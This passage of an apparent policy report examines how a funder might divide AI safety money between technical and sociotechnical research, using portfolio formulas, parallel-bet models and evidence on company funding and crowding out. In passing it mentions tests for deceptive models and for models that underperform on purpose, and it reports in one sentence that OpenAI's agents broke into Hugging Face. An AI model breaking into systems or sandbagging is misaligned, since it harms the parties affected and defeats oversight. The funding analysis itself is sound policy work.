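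Others argue that each kind of research depends on the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways present harms could make later catastrophes more likely. For instance, if misinformation weakened a government's response to a pandemic, research on misinformation would help address both present harms and catastrophic risks. The paper does not estimate how large these effects are.

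In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) warns technical researchers that any field's results may fail to help, depending on how others apply them. Krueger's *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes one way technical progress could backfire. Better alignment can make a model useful enough for companies to deploy widely, perhaps before anyone knows whether it is trustworthy.

Technical safety researchers and sociotechnical researchers can agree. Curtis and colleagues, whose group includes the technical safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Julian Michael, found considerable overlap in what the two sides want from AI. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records a two-day meeting between safety researchers and specialists in fairness and ethics. Joint experiments need much more money than such meetings.

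The trial by Kirk and colleagues required people who could alter a model's internal activity and people who could measure attachment and loneliness. Before the main trial, the team tested the altered models on 297 participants to check that the warmth changed as intended and the text stayed coherent. The team also needed ethics approval and had to monitor participants' welfare continuously. If each of the 21 sessions took 15 minutes, including questionnaires, and paid £12 an hour, payments to the 2,028 participants would come to about £128,000 before salaries and computing. The session length and pay rate are guesses, but a grant sized for a typical benchmark paper would not cover such a trial.

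Access to models is another constraint. Kirk and colleagues used an open-weight model much smaller than the leading systems, because their method requires control of a model's internals. Repeating the trial on a leading closed model would require the developer's cooperation, which a government institute may be able to get more easily than a university.

A funder would also have to review such proposals as a whole, because computer scientists alone might see nothing new in the steering method, and psychologists alone might see an ordinary trial with an expensive chatbot. Reviewers from both fields could ask what each half would be worth without the other. Here, the steering method alone would have shown only that researchers can make a model warmer, and a trial without it would have had no reliable way to vary the model's warmth.

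## How does portfolio theory divide a research budget?

A funder who sees merit in both sides' arguments still has to decide how much to give each field. The usual rule in economics is that the last pound spent in each should do equal good. If another £1m would do more good in sociotechnical research than in technical safety research, the funder should move money from technical safety to sociotechnical research until the difference disappears.

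To get a number from this rule, the funder has to say how important each field is and how quickly extra money loses its effect there. A simple formula for the total benefit, V, is:

V = wT × BT^a + wS × BS^a

BT and BS are the budgets for technical and sociotechnical research, in millions of pounds. The weights wT and wS are the benefit of the first £1m in each field. A field can have a low weight because the harm it addresses is small or because research would do little to reduce it. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast returns diminish. At a = 0.5, a field needs four times the money to do twice the good.

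An extra £1m adds roughly a × wT × BT^(a−1) to the benefit if it goes to technical research, and a × wS × BS^(a−1) if it goes to sociotechnical research. Setting these equal and rearranging gives the best ratio of the budgets:

BT/BS = (wT/wS)^(1/(1−a))

Suppose the funder has £100m, a is 0.5 and technical research is twice as important. The exponent 1/(1−a) is then 2, so the ratio is 2², or 4, and the funder should spend £80m on technical research and £20m on sociotechnical research. The ratio is 4 rather than 2 because of diminishing returns. If each field had £20m, an extra £1m would do twice as much good in technical research, so the funder should add to the technical budget until the return on an extra £1m has halved. With square-root returns, that happens when the budget has quadrupled to £80m.

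The split depends heavily on a, which nobody seems to have measured for either field. It would be 70/30 if a were 0.2 and 97/3 if a were 0.8. Strictly, the budgets also include everyone else's spending, so company money would change the funder's own split. But moderate mistakes waste fairly little money. If the right split is 80/20 and the funder chooses 50/50, it in effect wastes £10m of its £100m, because it gets the same benefit as £90m would have bought at the right split.

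### Fields that need each other

This formula gives a technical result the same value whether or not anyone does sociotechnical research, which is often wrong. To limit how far companion chatbots may imitate a relationship, a regulator would need both a reliable way to measure that imitation in a model and evidence about which users it harms, and would have little use for either alone.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Here it is the percentage by which the best ratio of budgets rises when the ratio of importance rises by 1%. In the first formula it equals 1/(1−a), which is 2 in the example. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and those with an elasticity below 1 are complements. For an elasticity of 0.5, a suitable formula is:

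V = 1 / (wT/BT + wS/BS)

If either budget shrinks towards zero, so does V, however large the other budget is. The best ratio of technical to sociotechnical funding is now (wT/wS)^0.5. If technical research is still twice as important, the ratio is about 1.41, a 59/41 split.

The table shows how much of the £100m each split would waste under the two assumptions, measured as before.

| Technical/sociotechnical split | Waste if substitutes (elasticity 2) | Waste if complements (elasticity 0.5) |
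|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | £20m | £100m |
| 80/20 | None | £22m |
| 67/33 | £2m | £3m |
| 59/41 | £5m | None |
| 50/50 | £10m | £3m |

Treating technical and sociotechnical research as substitutes when they are complements costs £22m, over four times as much as the opposite mistake. A funder who can't tell which they are could give 67% of the budget to technical research and 33% to sociotechnical research. That split would waste at most £3m, provided technical research is twice as important.

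The formula raises importance to the power of the elasticity, so the elasticity matters as much as importance. Suppose new evidence convinces the funder that technical research is ten times as important as sociotechnical research, rather than twice. The technical share should rise from 80% to 99% if the fields are substitutes, but only from 59% to 76% if they are complements. Much of the dispute between the two communities is about importance, and that dispute affects the budget much less if the fields are complements.

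No one seems to have estimated the elasticity for AI research. It is probably low within a single problem, such as companion chatbots, and much higher between unrelated problems. For example, a study of AI and wages doesn't depend on a test for biological weapons or make one more useful. So a funder might reasonably use something like the 59/41 calculation for a programme on one problem and something like the 80/20 calculation to choose among problems.

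The complements formula can mislead when the elasticity is close to zero. The split then approaches half for each field, whatever the weights, only because the formula measures both inputs in pounds. If every capability test needed one field study, and the field study cost three times as much, the right split would be 25% for tests and 75% for field studies.

### Why Markowitz's theory transfers badly

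The formulas above treat returns as certain. Finance has a well-known theory of how to choose a portfolio when they aren't, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It judges a set of shares by its expected return and its variance, which measures how widely the return could stray from what the investor expects. For two shares, with a fraction x of the money in the first, the variance is:

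x²s1² + (1−x)²s2² + 2x(1−x) × r × s1 × s2

Here s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the two returns (the square roots of their variances), and r is the correlation between them. Suppose an investor splits money equally between two shares that have the same expected return and a standard deviation of 20% each. The portfolio's standard deviation is 20% if the shares always move together (r = 1), but about 14% if they move independently (r = 0). The lower risk doesn't reduce the expected return, which is the same in both cases.

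Research has no prices from which to calculate these numbers. Analysts use years of price records to estimate how shares move together, and nobody has such a record for interpretability. Even a perfect record of outcomes wouldn't be enough, as Wallace and Rafols (2015) argue in *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy*, because people value the outcomes differently and a funder can't add them up into one return.

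Research returns are also very skewed, and using variance to measure risk penalizes unexpectedly large successes. Suppose one project is certain to produce a benefit of 10, while another has a 5% chance of producing 400 and otherwise produces nothing. The second project's average benefit is 20, but its standard deviation is 87, so a cautious investor might refuse it. A public funder could support 50 independent projects of that kind and have a 92% chance of at least one success, which may be enough when the goal is something like a reliable test for deception.

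An investor can sell a share tomorrow, but a funder who learns after three years that a field study is failing can't get the money back. A large funder also changes the returns it is trying to predict, whereas most investors are too small to affect the companies they invest in. The Alignment Project's £27m, for example, may draw new researchers into alignment, or it may mostly raise the pay of existing ones if the money arrives too fast.

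The point about correlation still holds without prices or a bell-shaped distribution. A funder should spread its money over projects that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, warn that correlations between lines of research are hard to determine, particularly when their goals and methods are very different. But a funder can still ask what single event would make several projects fail at once. If future models stop producing readable traces of their reasoning, many monitoring projects will fail together. Field studies that rely on company data could all end if one company withdraws access, and the American grants on discrimination and misinformation were all exposed to one change of government.

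Technical AI safety and sociotechnical research face different risks, which is a modest reason to fund both. But they also share some. For example, very fast progress in AI could make a four-year sociotechnical trial and a four-year alignment project obsolete at the same time.

### Parallel bets

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs at once. The case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes for much less than the whole system. Nelson also emphasised how much early work would reduce uncertainty, since funding parallel work is worthwhile when a funder can soon see which options to drop.

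Tests for deception meet these conditions fairly well. Suppose each of three methods has a 30% chance of working, and a pilot costing £1m would show whether it does. One pilot gives the funder a 30% chance of finding a method that works. Three pilots give it a 66% chance if the methods fail independently, but still 30% if they all succeed or fail together.

A case in between is more realistic. Suppose the three methods share an assumption about how models represent lies, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each method works 60% of the time if it is. Each still has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 47%. If a funder replaces one of them with a weaker method that has only a 20% chance but doesn't need the assumption, the chance that at least one works rises to 54%. A panel that ranked the four methods by their individual chances would have rejected the weaker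 one.

The number of parallel projects should depend on what each one costs. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) found that when the value of outcomes is uncertain and skewed, the best number of attempts falls as the cost of each rises. That suggests funding many small computational studies at once but fewer large trials with people, in both fields. Trials can also have cheap prototypes, such as the small test that Kirk and colleagues ran before their main trial.

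Left to themselves, researchers may not spread out enough. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray crystallography gives any individual a better chance than guesswork with models, so every chemist chooses it, and nobody tries the method that might have worked. Kitcher lets the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers be p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest chance it could ever reach and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Assuming that at most one of two methods will succeed, the best number to put on the better one, out of N researchers, is:

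n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

For example, take 100 researchers, ceilings of 60% and 30%, and k = 0.02. The best plan puts 67 people on the better method and 33 on the weaker one, which gives a 59% chance of success, compared with 52% if all 100 work on the better method. But if each person adds less, with k = 0.005, everyone should work on the better method, because it is still far from its ceiling.

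Kitcher also considers methods that make slow progress until they have a critical mass of researchers. If each method needs less than half the workforce to reach its ceiling, the community should pursue both. If the better method could make good use of every researcher, they should all work on it. By the same reasoning, a small foundation might do best to support one field properly, while a government can afford both.

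The chemists in the portfolio model share one goal, so the model fits choices within a field better than the choice between fields. Interpretability probes and tests of an AI system's written answers are rival ways to catch a system that underperforms on purpose, whereas interpretability and labour economics have different goals.

Later models support conflicting conclusions about how much researchers should diversify. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists exploring a landscape whose height represents the importance of what they could find. Scientists who followed others did worse than those who worked alone, and mavericks, who avoided approaches others had tried, did better. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in that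 work and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the result that everyone should be a maverick to implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's model, a mixture of explorers and followers is beneficial, with one restriction.

Weisberg reports in a project summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that Kitcher's model behaves quite differently when two of its key assumptions are slightly weakened. Funders can learn from this literature that it's sometimes worth backing a method most experts think inferior, but they shouldn't use it to set percentages of a budget.

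### How different are the projects?

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, splits diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the money is spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Claims of diversification often fail to distinguish these properties. For example, a funder might call itself diversified because it supports 20 projects, even though all of them are on interpretability. To combine the three properties, Stirling takes every pair of categories, multiplies their shares of the money by a measure of the difference between them, and adds up the results.

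Suppose one funder divides its money evenly among five kinds of interpretability, and rates the difference between any two of them as 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair's score is the product of its two budget shares and the difference between them, or 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. There are ten pairs, so the portfolio scores 0.08. Another funder puts 80% into one kind of interpretability and 20% into field studies, and rates the difference between them as 1. Its portfolio scores 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16. By this measure the second portfolio is twice as diverse, despite having fewer categories and a less even split.

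To diversify, a funder has to give money to projects it would otherwise have ranked lower. Stirling therefore adds the diversity score, multiplied by a number δ, to the value of the individual projects. If technical research is worth 2 per pound and sociotechnical research 1, with no diminishing returns, and the difference between the two fields is scored as 1, the best technical share is 1/2 + 1/(2δ) for any δ above 1. Technical research gets 75% of the budget when δ is 2, 60% when δ is 5, and all of it when δ is 1 or below.

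The value of δ expresses how little the funder trusts its own estimates and how much it wants to avoid becoming locked into one approach, so no experiment could reveal the right value. Stirling recommends trying different values and different people's judgements to see how the best portfolio changes, and he doesn't claim that the method finds a single optimum. His formula can also raise or lower each pair's contribution depending on how well its members work together, which would let a funder reward combining a capability test with a field study on the same problem.

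Wallace and Rafols use the same distinction between uncertainty and disagreement to give two reasons to diversify. Vaccine researchers might pursue several technical routes because nobody knows which will work. A health funder might also pay for research on hygiene and disease surveillance, partly because people disagree about which outcomes matter most. Paying for five kinds of interpretability research addresses uncertainty about what will work, but not the concerns of taxpayers who care more about AI's effects on hiring or loneliness.

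They also recommend comparing whole portfolios at a medium scale, rather than ranking projects separately. A country's entire research budget is too big for anyone to see how the projects interact, while ordinary expert review is enough for a handful of similar projects. For AI, the right scale might be all the research a funder supports on companion chatbots, or on cyberattacks. Comparing portfolios would also show whether the funder's spending matches its stated aims. Not every funder needs to diversify. If several funders would benefit from progress in an area, one of them may do more good by specialising.

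### When funders disagree about importance

So far the weights have come from a single decision-maker, but boards and ministries contain people with very different views. Suppose a foundation's board has two equal factions. One thinks technical research is three times as important as sociotechnical research, and the other thinks sociotechnical research is twice as important as technical. Under the first formula, with a = 0.5 and £100m to spend, the first faction would give £90m to technical research and the second would give it £20m, with the rest going to sociotechnical research.

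The board could average the factions' weights, but it first has to put them on a common scale, for instance by making each faction's two weights add up to 1. The technical weights become 0.75 and 0.33, which average 0.54 and give a 58/42 split. Averaging the raw weights, 3 and 1 for the technical faction and 1 and 2 for the other, would give 64/36 instead. With raw weights, if the technical faction raised its technical weight from 3 to 300, on the grounds that extinction would also destroy all future generations, technical research would get nearly the whole budget.

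The board could instead minimise the largest regret, where a faction's regret is the amount it thinks the board has wasted. This gives a 57/43 split, at which each faction thinks the board has wasted £15m.

The board could also give each faction £50m to spend as it likes. If each applies its preferred split to its own money, the total comes to 55/45. But each faction can see what the other is doing. The technical faction wants £90m in total to go to technical research, so it has an incentive to spend its whole £50m there. The other faction has the same incentive to spend everything on sociotechnical research, and if both do so, the total comes to 50/50.

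| Rule | Split | Waste in the technical faction's view | Waste in the sociotechnical faction's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, each faction's weights adding up to 1 | 58/42 | £14m | £16m |
| Smallest worst regret | 57/43 | £15m | £15m |
| Half the money each, ignoring the other faction | 55/45 | £16m | £13m |
| Half the money each, responding to the other faction | 50/50 | £20m | £10m |

The rules give nearly the same split here, so a board like this one shouldn't spend months choosing between them. The splits differ more when one view is much more credible or has much more support. If the technical view deserves 80% of the weight, averaging gives 80/20, and separate budgets in the same proportion give 76/24 if the factions ignore each other. The regret rule still gives 57/43 because it doesn't depend on how likely each view is to be right, so it is a poor choice once the board has any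 real evidence about which one is.

Averaging seems best when the factions disagree about facts, such as the chance that AI agents will escape control. Separate budgets are easier to defend when the factions disagree about values, such as how much future generations count, because there is no neutral way to weigh one view against the other. But separate budgets could leave joint projects underfunded, because each faction might wait for the other to pay. A board that divides its money this way should probably reserve some for projects that both factions want but neither would fund alone.

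The two factions would also disagree less if the two kinds of research are complements. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would choose 63/37 and 41/59, so the gap between them would shrink from 70 percentage points to 22.

### Do funders choose the risky projects?

The portfolio approach assumes that grant panels will pick the risky projects a good portfolio needs. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) reviews evidence that they tend not to, starting with the trouble the pioneers of mRNA drugs had getting grants. A later review by Franzoni and Veugelers covers eight studies of funders in the United States and Europe, and concludes that novel projects, and researchers with a record of novel work, are at a disadvantage.

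One of those studies suggests that the problem arises in panel meetings. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish private funder, has reviewers score each proposal independently and then brings a panel together to choose. Over ten years, the independent reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to get funding than conventional ones with the same score and budget. The average success rate was 21.4%, so this lowered their chances by 7% to 9%.

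That penalty is small for any one proposal, but researchers may respond to it. Young applicants who were rejected by the European Research Council and could reapply went on to do less novel work, even though the EU set up the council partly to fund risky science. Funders can also make safe choices without a review panel. Between 1990 and 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme directors make small exploratory grants without outside review, but they spent only a small part of the money available.

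Franzoni and Veugelers give two explanations that bear on portfolios. Panels usually judge proposals one by one, so they cannot balance a risky project against a safe one. Many funders also ask for a single impact score, so a reviewer who sees a small chance of a breakthrough gives the same low mark as one who sees a near-certain minor result. Asking for separate scores for the size of the benefit and its probability would at least distinguish the two cases.

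Interdisciplinary projects face a similar problem. A study of Britain's engineering and physical sciences council, cited by Franzoni and Veugelers, found that interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win grants, but those that won tended to be more successful. This is consistent with panels holding them to a higher standard. The council is part of UKRI, so the result is worrying for research that needs both computer scientists and psychologists.

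None of the eight studies is about AI. Most measure novelty, for example by unusual combinations of keywords or cited journals, and a novel proposal can still be bad. Franzoni and Veugelers accept this, and say it is still an open question whether funding more novel proposals would produce more breakthroughs. For a funder dividing money between two fields, the safest inference is that a panel left to itself will tend to favour conventional projects in both.

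Longer grants that tolerate early failure may encourage riskier, higher-impact research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared American biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, with similarly accomplished biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Howard Hughes tolerated early failure and let researchers change direction, while NIH grants had shorter review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance for failure at renewal. The study weighted the NIH group to resemble the Howard Hughes group, then compared how each group's work changed over time. Howard Hughes researchers produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer topics. They also had more flops, which suggests that they were taking more risks.

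The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and Howard Hughes chooses very promising people. Weighting can account for their past publications, but not for everything the selectors noticed about them. According to the blog Nintil, which examined the study, the effect may be too large to be true, and the model is unlikely to work beyond a narrow elite. The study also can't show which feature of the grants mattered, since Howard Hughes both gives longer support and doesn't ask for preliminary results.

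Long grants also make it harder to change the division of money. A funder that commits its whole budget for seven years can't respond if the weights or the technology change after two. Staged funding, where researchers get part of the money first and the rest after a review, lets the funder adjust. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, it suits projects that can start small and test an idea quickly, which are the exception in the natural sciences because equipment costs so much. Many computational AI studies in both fields fit that description. A study that follows chatbot users for several years doesn't, because half of it may be worth almost nothing. A funder should either commit to the whole study or not fund it.

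## Which research would companies pay for without public money?

The portfolio formula covers all the money that reaches the two fields, but a public funder controls only part of it. If AI companies already pay for a lot of technical work, a funder that applies the best ratio to its own grants will leave total funding weighted too heavily toward technical work.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the funder has £100m and the best overall ratio of technical to sociotechnical spending is 4 to 1. Suppose also that companies already spend £300m on technical safety work that is as useful to the public as the work a grant would fund, and nothing on sociotechnical research. Total spending is then £400m, and the best split is £320m for technical research and £80m for sociotechnical research. The funder should therefore put only £20m into technical research and the other £80m into sociotechnical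 research. If it split its own money 80/20 instead, the totals would be £380m and £20m, a ratio of 19 to 1.

But much of companies' work may not replace public research. If only a third of it does, it counts as £100m. The total is then £200m, the best split is £160m to £40m, and the public money should be split 60/40.

| Company technical work that counts | Company sociotechnical work that counts | Best split of the public £100m (technical/sociotechnical) |
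|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80/20 |
| £100m | None | 60/40 |
| £300m | None | 20/80 |
| £400m or more | None | 0/100 |
| £300m | £25m | 40/60 |

All these inputs are illustrative. There seems to be no reliable public total for AI companies' spending on safety research, let alone for how much of that research a grant would duplicate.

The last row shows that even small amounts of company money for sociotechnical research can substantially change how public money should be divided. An extra £10m of company technical work moves £2m of public money towards sociotechnical research, while the same amount of company sociotechnical work moves £8m towards technical research. If the two fields are complements, company technical work has a stronger effect. Under the formula that gave 59/41, £100m of equivalent company work changes the best public split to 17/83.

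### What companies fund, and why

Customers won't pay much for a model that ignores instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to fund the alignment research that makes models usable. They also need to protect their models from thieves and their users from attackers, and testing a model before release lowers the risk of a scandal. They gain much less from methods that rivals can copy, theory that may take a decade to become useful, or evidence that their own products harm people.

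Published research partly fits this pattern. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six leading American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. If one counts reliability as part of safety, safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). But the companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and their interest in bias faded.

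Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in use. Their counts give these rates per 1,000 generative AI papers:

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |

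Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, which makes commercial sense, since a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product. They wrote about misinformation only a third as often as universities did. The two groups wrote about flattery and persuasion at the same rate, and neither published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues emphasise that only 4% of company papers covered any of the high-risk subjects, but only 6% of university papers did, so academics won't necessarily study the subjects that companies neglect.

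The keyword search would miss a paper on loneliness or emotional reliance that used none of the chosen words. The dataset also leaves out the reports that companies publish alongside new models, which describe much of their testing.

Companies also favour technical research when they give grants to outsiders. In August 2026 the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 per project for safety research on open-weight models. Every topic suggested in the lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) is technical, including safeguards that survive retraining. Amazon supports academic work on alignment through research awards and university centres, according to a company document quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

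These schemes pay for some methods that everyone can use, so companies don't leave shared research entirely to public funders. However, the Thinking Machines grants consist of credits for Tinker, the company's own product for training models, and credits don't pay a salary. If a public grant paid a researcher's salary, the researcher could use the credits to complete a study, and company and public money would then be complements rather than substitutes.

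Independent checks are harder to get from companies, partly because outsiders lack the data. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of what users ask, how models respond and which safeguards fail. Those records could reveal bias or manipulation, so companies risk lawsuits if they release them. They propose giving approved researchers limited access, auditors more, and regulators the power to demand the rest, with legal protection for companies that share data in good faith. Without an arrangement like this, an extra £10m for studies of deployed chatbots could mostly buy surveys and experiments on older models.

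### Does public money displace company money?

The example assumes that companies spend the same amount whatever the funder does. They might cut back when public money arrives, which economists call crowding out. In the version where £100m of company work counts, the best public split is 60/40 if companies don't cut back, but it would be 0/100 if they withdrew 50p of equivalent work for every public pound spent on technical research.

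The most careful test comes from medicine. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the way the NIH awards grants. Each institute ranks applications by review score and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are of similar quality, so some research areas, by luck, get more money than expected. The study used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10m for an area leads to 2.7 more patents by private firms.

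That figure covers all private patents in related areas, including those that didn't cite NIH-funded work. It would have been about zero if public research had merely replaced company research. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. It also measures patents rather than spending, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that firms might have invested less and still patented more, for instance by hiring NIH-trained scientists.

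Something similar could well happen in technical safety, where a published method for detecting deception might make a company's own research more productive. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a drug company can patent and sell what it learns from public science, while an AI company may earn nothing from a safer model. The study is even less relevant to sociotechnical research, because a company's response to a promising drug target is a poor guide to how it would respond to evidence that its product makes people lonely.

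The best-known evidence on grants to firms concerns energy start-ups. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared applicants that narrowly won small grants from the US Department of Energy with those that narrowly lost. An early award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, the chance rose from 10% to 19%. The effect was stronger for firms that were short of money.

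First-stage awards, usually about $150,000, did much more than the $1m second-stage awards, which had almost no measurable effect, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of this and later work. One reason is that nearly 40% of first-stage winners didn't apply for the second stage, and many of those had already found investors. Awards to larger firms that won repeatedly seemed to crowd out private investment.

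A small independent testing group resembles Howell's cash-strapped start-ups in some ways, while a leading AI company is more like the repeat winners. So a public grant to the testing group is more likely than one to the company to pay for work that wouldn't otherwise happen. This is only an analogy, since a non-profit can't raise venture capital and Howell didn't measure anything like safety.

*The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022) combined 37 studies of public support for company research. On average, an extra $1 of support led firms to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money. Of the 347 estimates for subsidies, 8.4% indicated crowding out. If AI companies reacted like the average firm in the review, the 60/40 split would become 64/36. An earlier review of 52 studies, *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh,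 2016), also rejected crowding out but found no substantial extra spending.

These averages are reassuring about total research budgets, but they describe firms that receive the support themselves, while a public AI funder mostly pays universities and institutes. The averages also don't show changes within a firm. An AI company could keep its research budget constant and move ten people from safety to capabilities because a government institute now runs the tests they used to run. That would be the kind of crowding out that matters here, and it would not show up in a study of total spending.

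Public money may have attracted company money in Britain, where OpenAI added £5.6m to the Alignment Project, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI would have spent that money on similar research anyway. Overall, the evidence makes it unlikely that public funding completely replaces company spending, but it isn't enough to estimate how much is replaced in AI safety.

### How far does company money shape research?

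Even if companies add money, they may steer research towards their own interests. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined funding statements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

In the last five years of the data, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. The funding itself may not explain the difference, because companies can choose strong researchers and they release software that many papers cite.

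The paper's best-known figures are weaker evidence. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. It usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation tends to give smaller groups higher percentages, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest.

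The title also refers to "greater insularity", but the effect is small. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than papers with other funding did. The equivalent gap was larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also cited only slightly more recent work, with references averaging 4.8 years old, compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers.

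Gnewuch and Ruas didn't test whether company money changes what researchers find, and their data stop just as ChatGPT appeared. Papers by a company's own staff may count as unfunded if they don't acknowledge their employer's funding. The study shows that company-funded work gets a lot of attention, which is some reason to want well-funded alternatives, but it is poor evidence that this work is insular.

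According to NBER's summary of a study of 22 American universities, researchers who lost federal funding published less, especially basic research, but became twice as likely to be inventors on a patent. This was partly because private funders stepped in and kept more of the results for commercial use. If the same is true of AI safety, a pound of company money is worth less to other developers and to regulators than a pound of public money.

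### How much of the company work should count?

Defenders of public spending on technical safety can therefore argue that the £300m in the example should shrink to £100m or less. Companies may keep their results secret. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. A secret fix still protects the company's own customers, so it should count for something, but rivals can't adopt it and outsiders can't check it.

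Company research can also be skewed without anyone falsifying a result, because managers decide which studies to run and which to publish. They can also drop a subject, as the declining interest in bias suggests.

Competition could limit how much safety research companies pay for. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing from capability research to safety delays progress less when capability research already has a large share. In the model, capability research becomes a better source than customers once its share passes 64%. One developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On these figures, capability research would be the better source, but a company that fears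 falling behind may refuse to cut it.

These objections are strong for independent tests and long-range theory, but weak for teaching a model to follow instructions, which every developer has to do anyway. A funder that accepts the 60/40 split should therefore spend the £60m mainly on independent tests and long-range theory. Treating all technical research as one field could mislead the funder, since companies might spend £300m on making products usable and leave independent testing as poorly funded as any sociotechnical subject.

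Companies do pay for some sociotechnical research. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2m to an international network studying how AI affects children. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. OpenAI had already worked with MIT on the trial of chatbot use and loneliness. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an older study, which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. Financial ties include more than funding for the paper itself, so this doesn't mean companies paid for 59% of the research.

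Charitable spending on social causes is easy to mistake for research funding. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $50m to 163 American non-profits, 25 times the pledge for research on children. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes the recipients as providers of community services, arts and journalism, so almost none of the money should count as research funding.

Much larger sums may come from philanthropy. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Many of Anthropic's founders and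 staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety among other causes (The New Indian Express, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). If 1% of the $40bn went to technical safety research, it would provide $400m a year, ten times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend through its 2025 call for proposals.

A public funder that believed this forecast would shift towards sociotechnical research now. But the money isn't independent of the companies, even when a foundation distributes it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called in two outside groups. One was Redwood Research, which has a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is starting to depend on what those companies are worth.

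If companies' share prices fell, they would probably cut safety research just when the new foundations had less to give. A public funder that had left technical research to them would then have to rebuild it almost from nothing. That is a reason to keep funding some independent technical groups, even in years when the funder's calculations justify giving them very little.

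## What happened when earlier science programmes reserved money for social research?

A funder who fears that a field will lose out when money is tight can reserve part of the budget for it in advance, which is called an earmark. American agencies used earmarks, or something close to them, for social research on genetics, nanotechnology and synthetic biology (the engineering of living cells). Climate research had no general earmark, so it gives a rough idea of how much money social research receives without one.

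| Programme | Share for social research | Who controlled the money | What it produced | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, US part | 3%, later at least 5% | The agencies running the project | Medical guidelines, consent rules, groundwork for a 2008 law | No route into policy, little independence |
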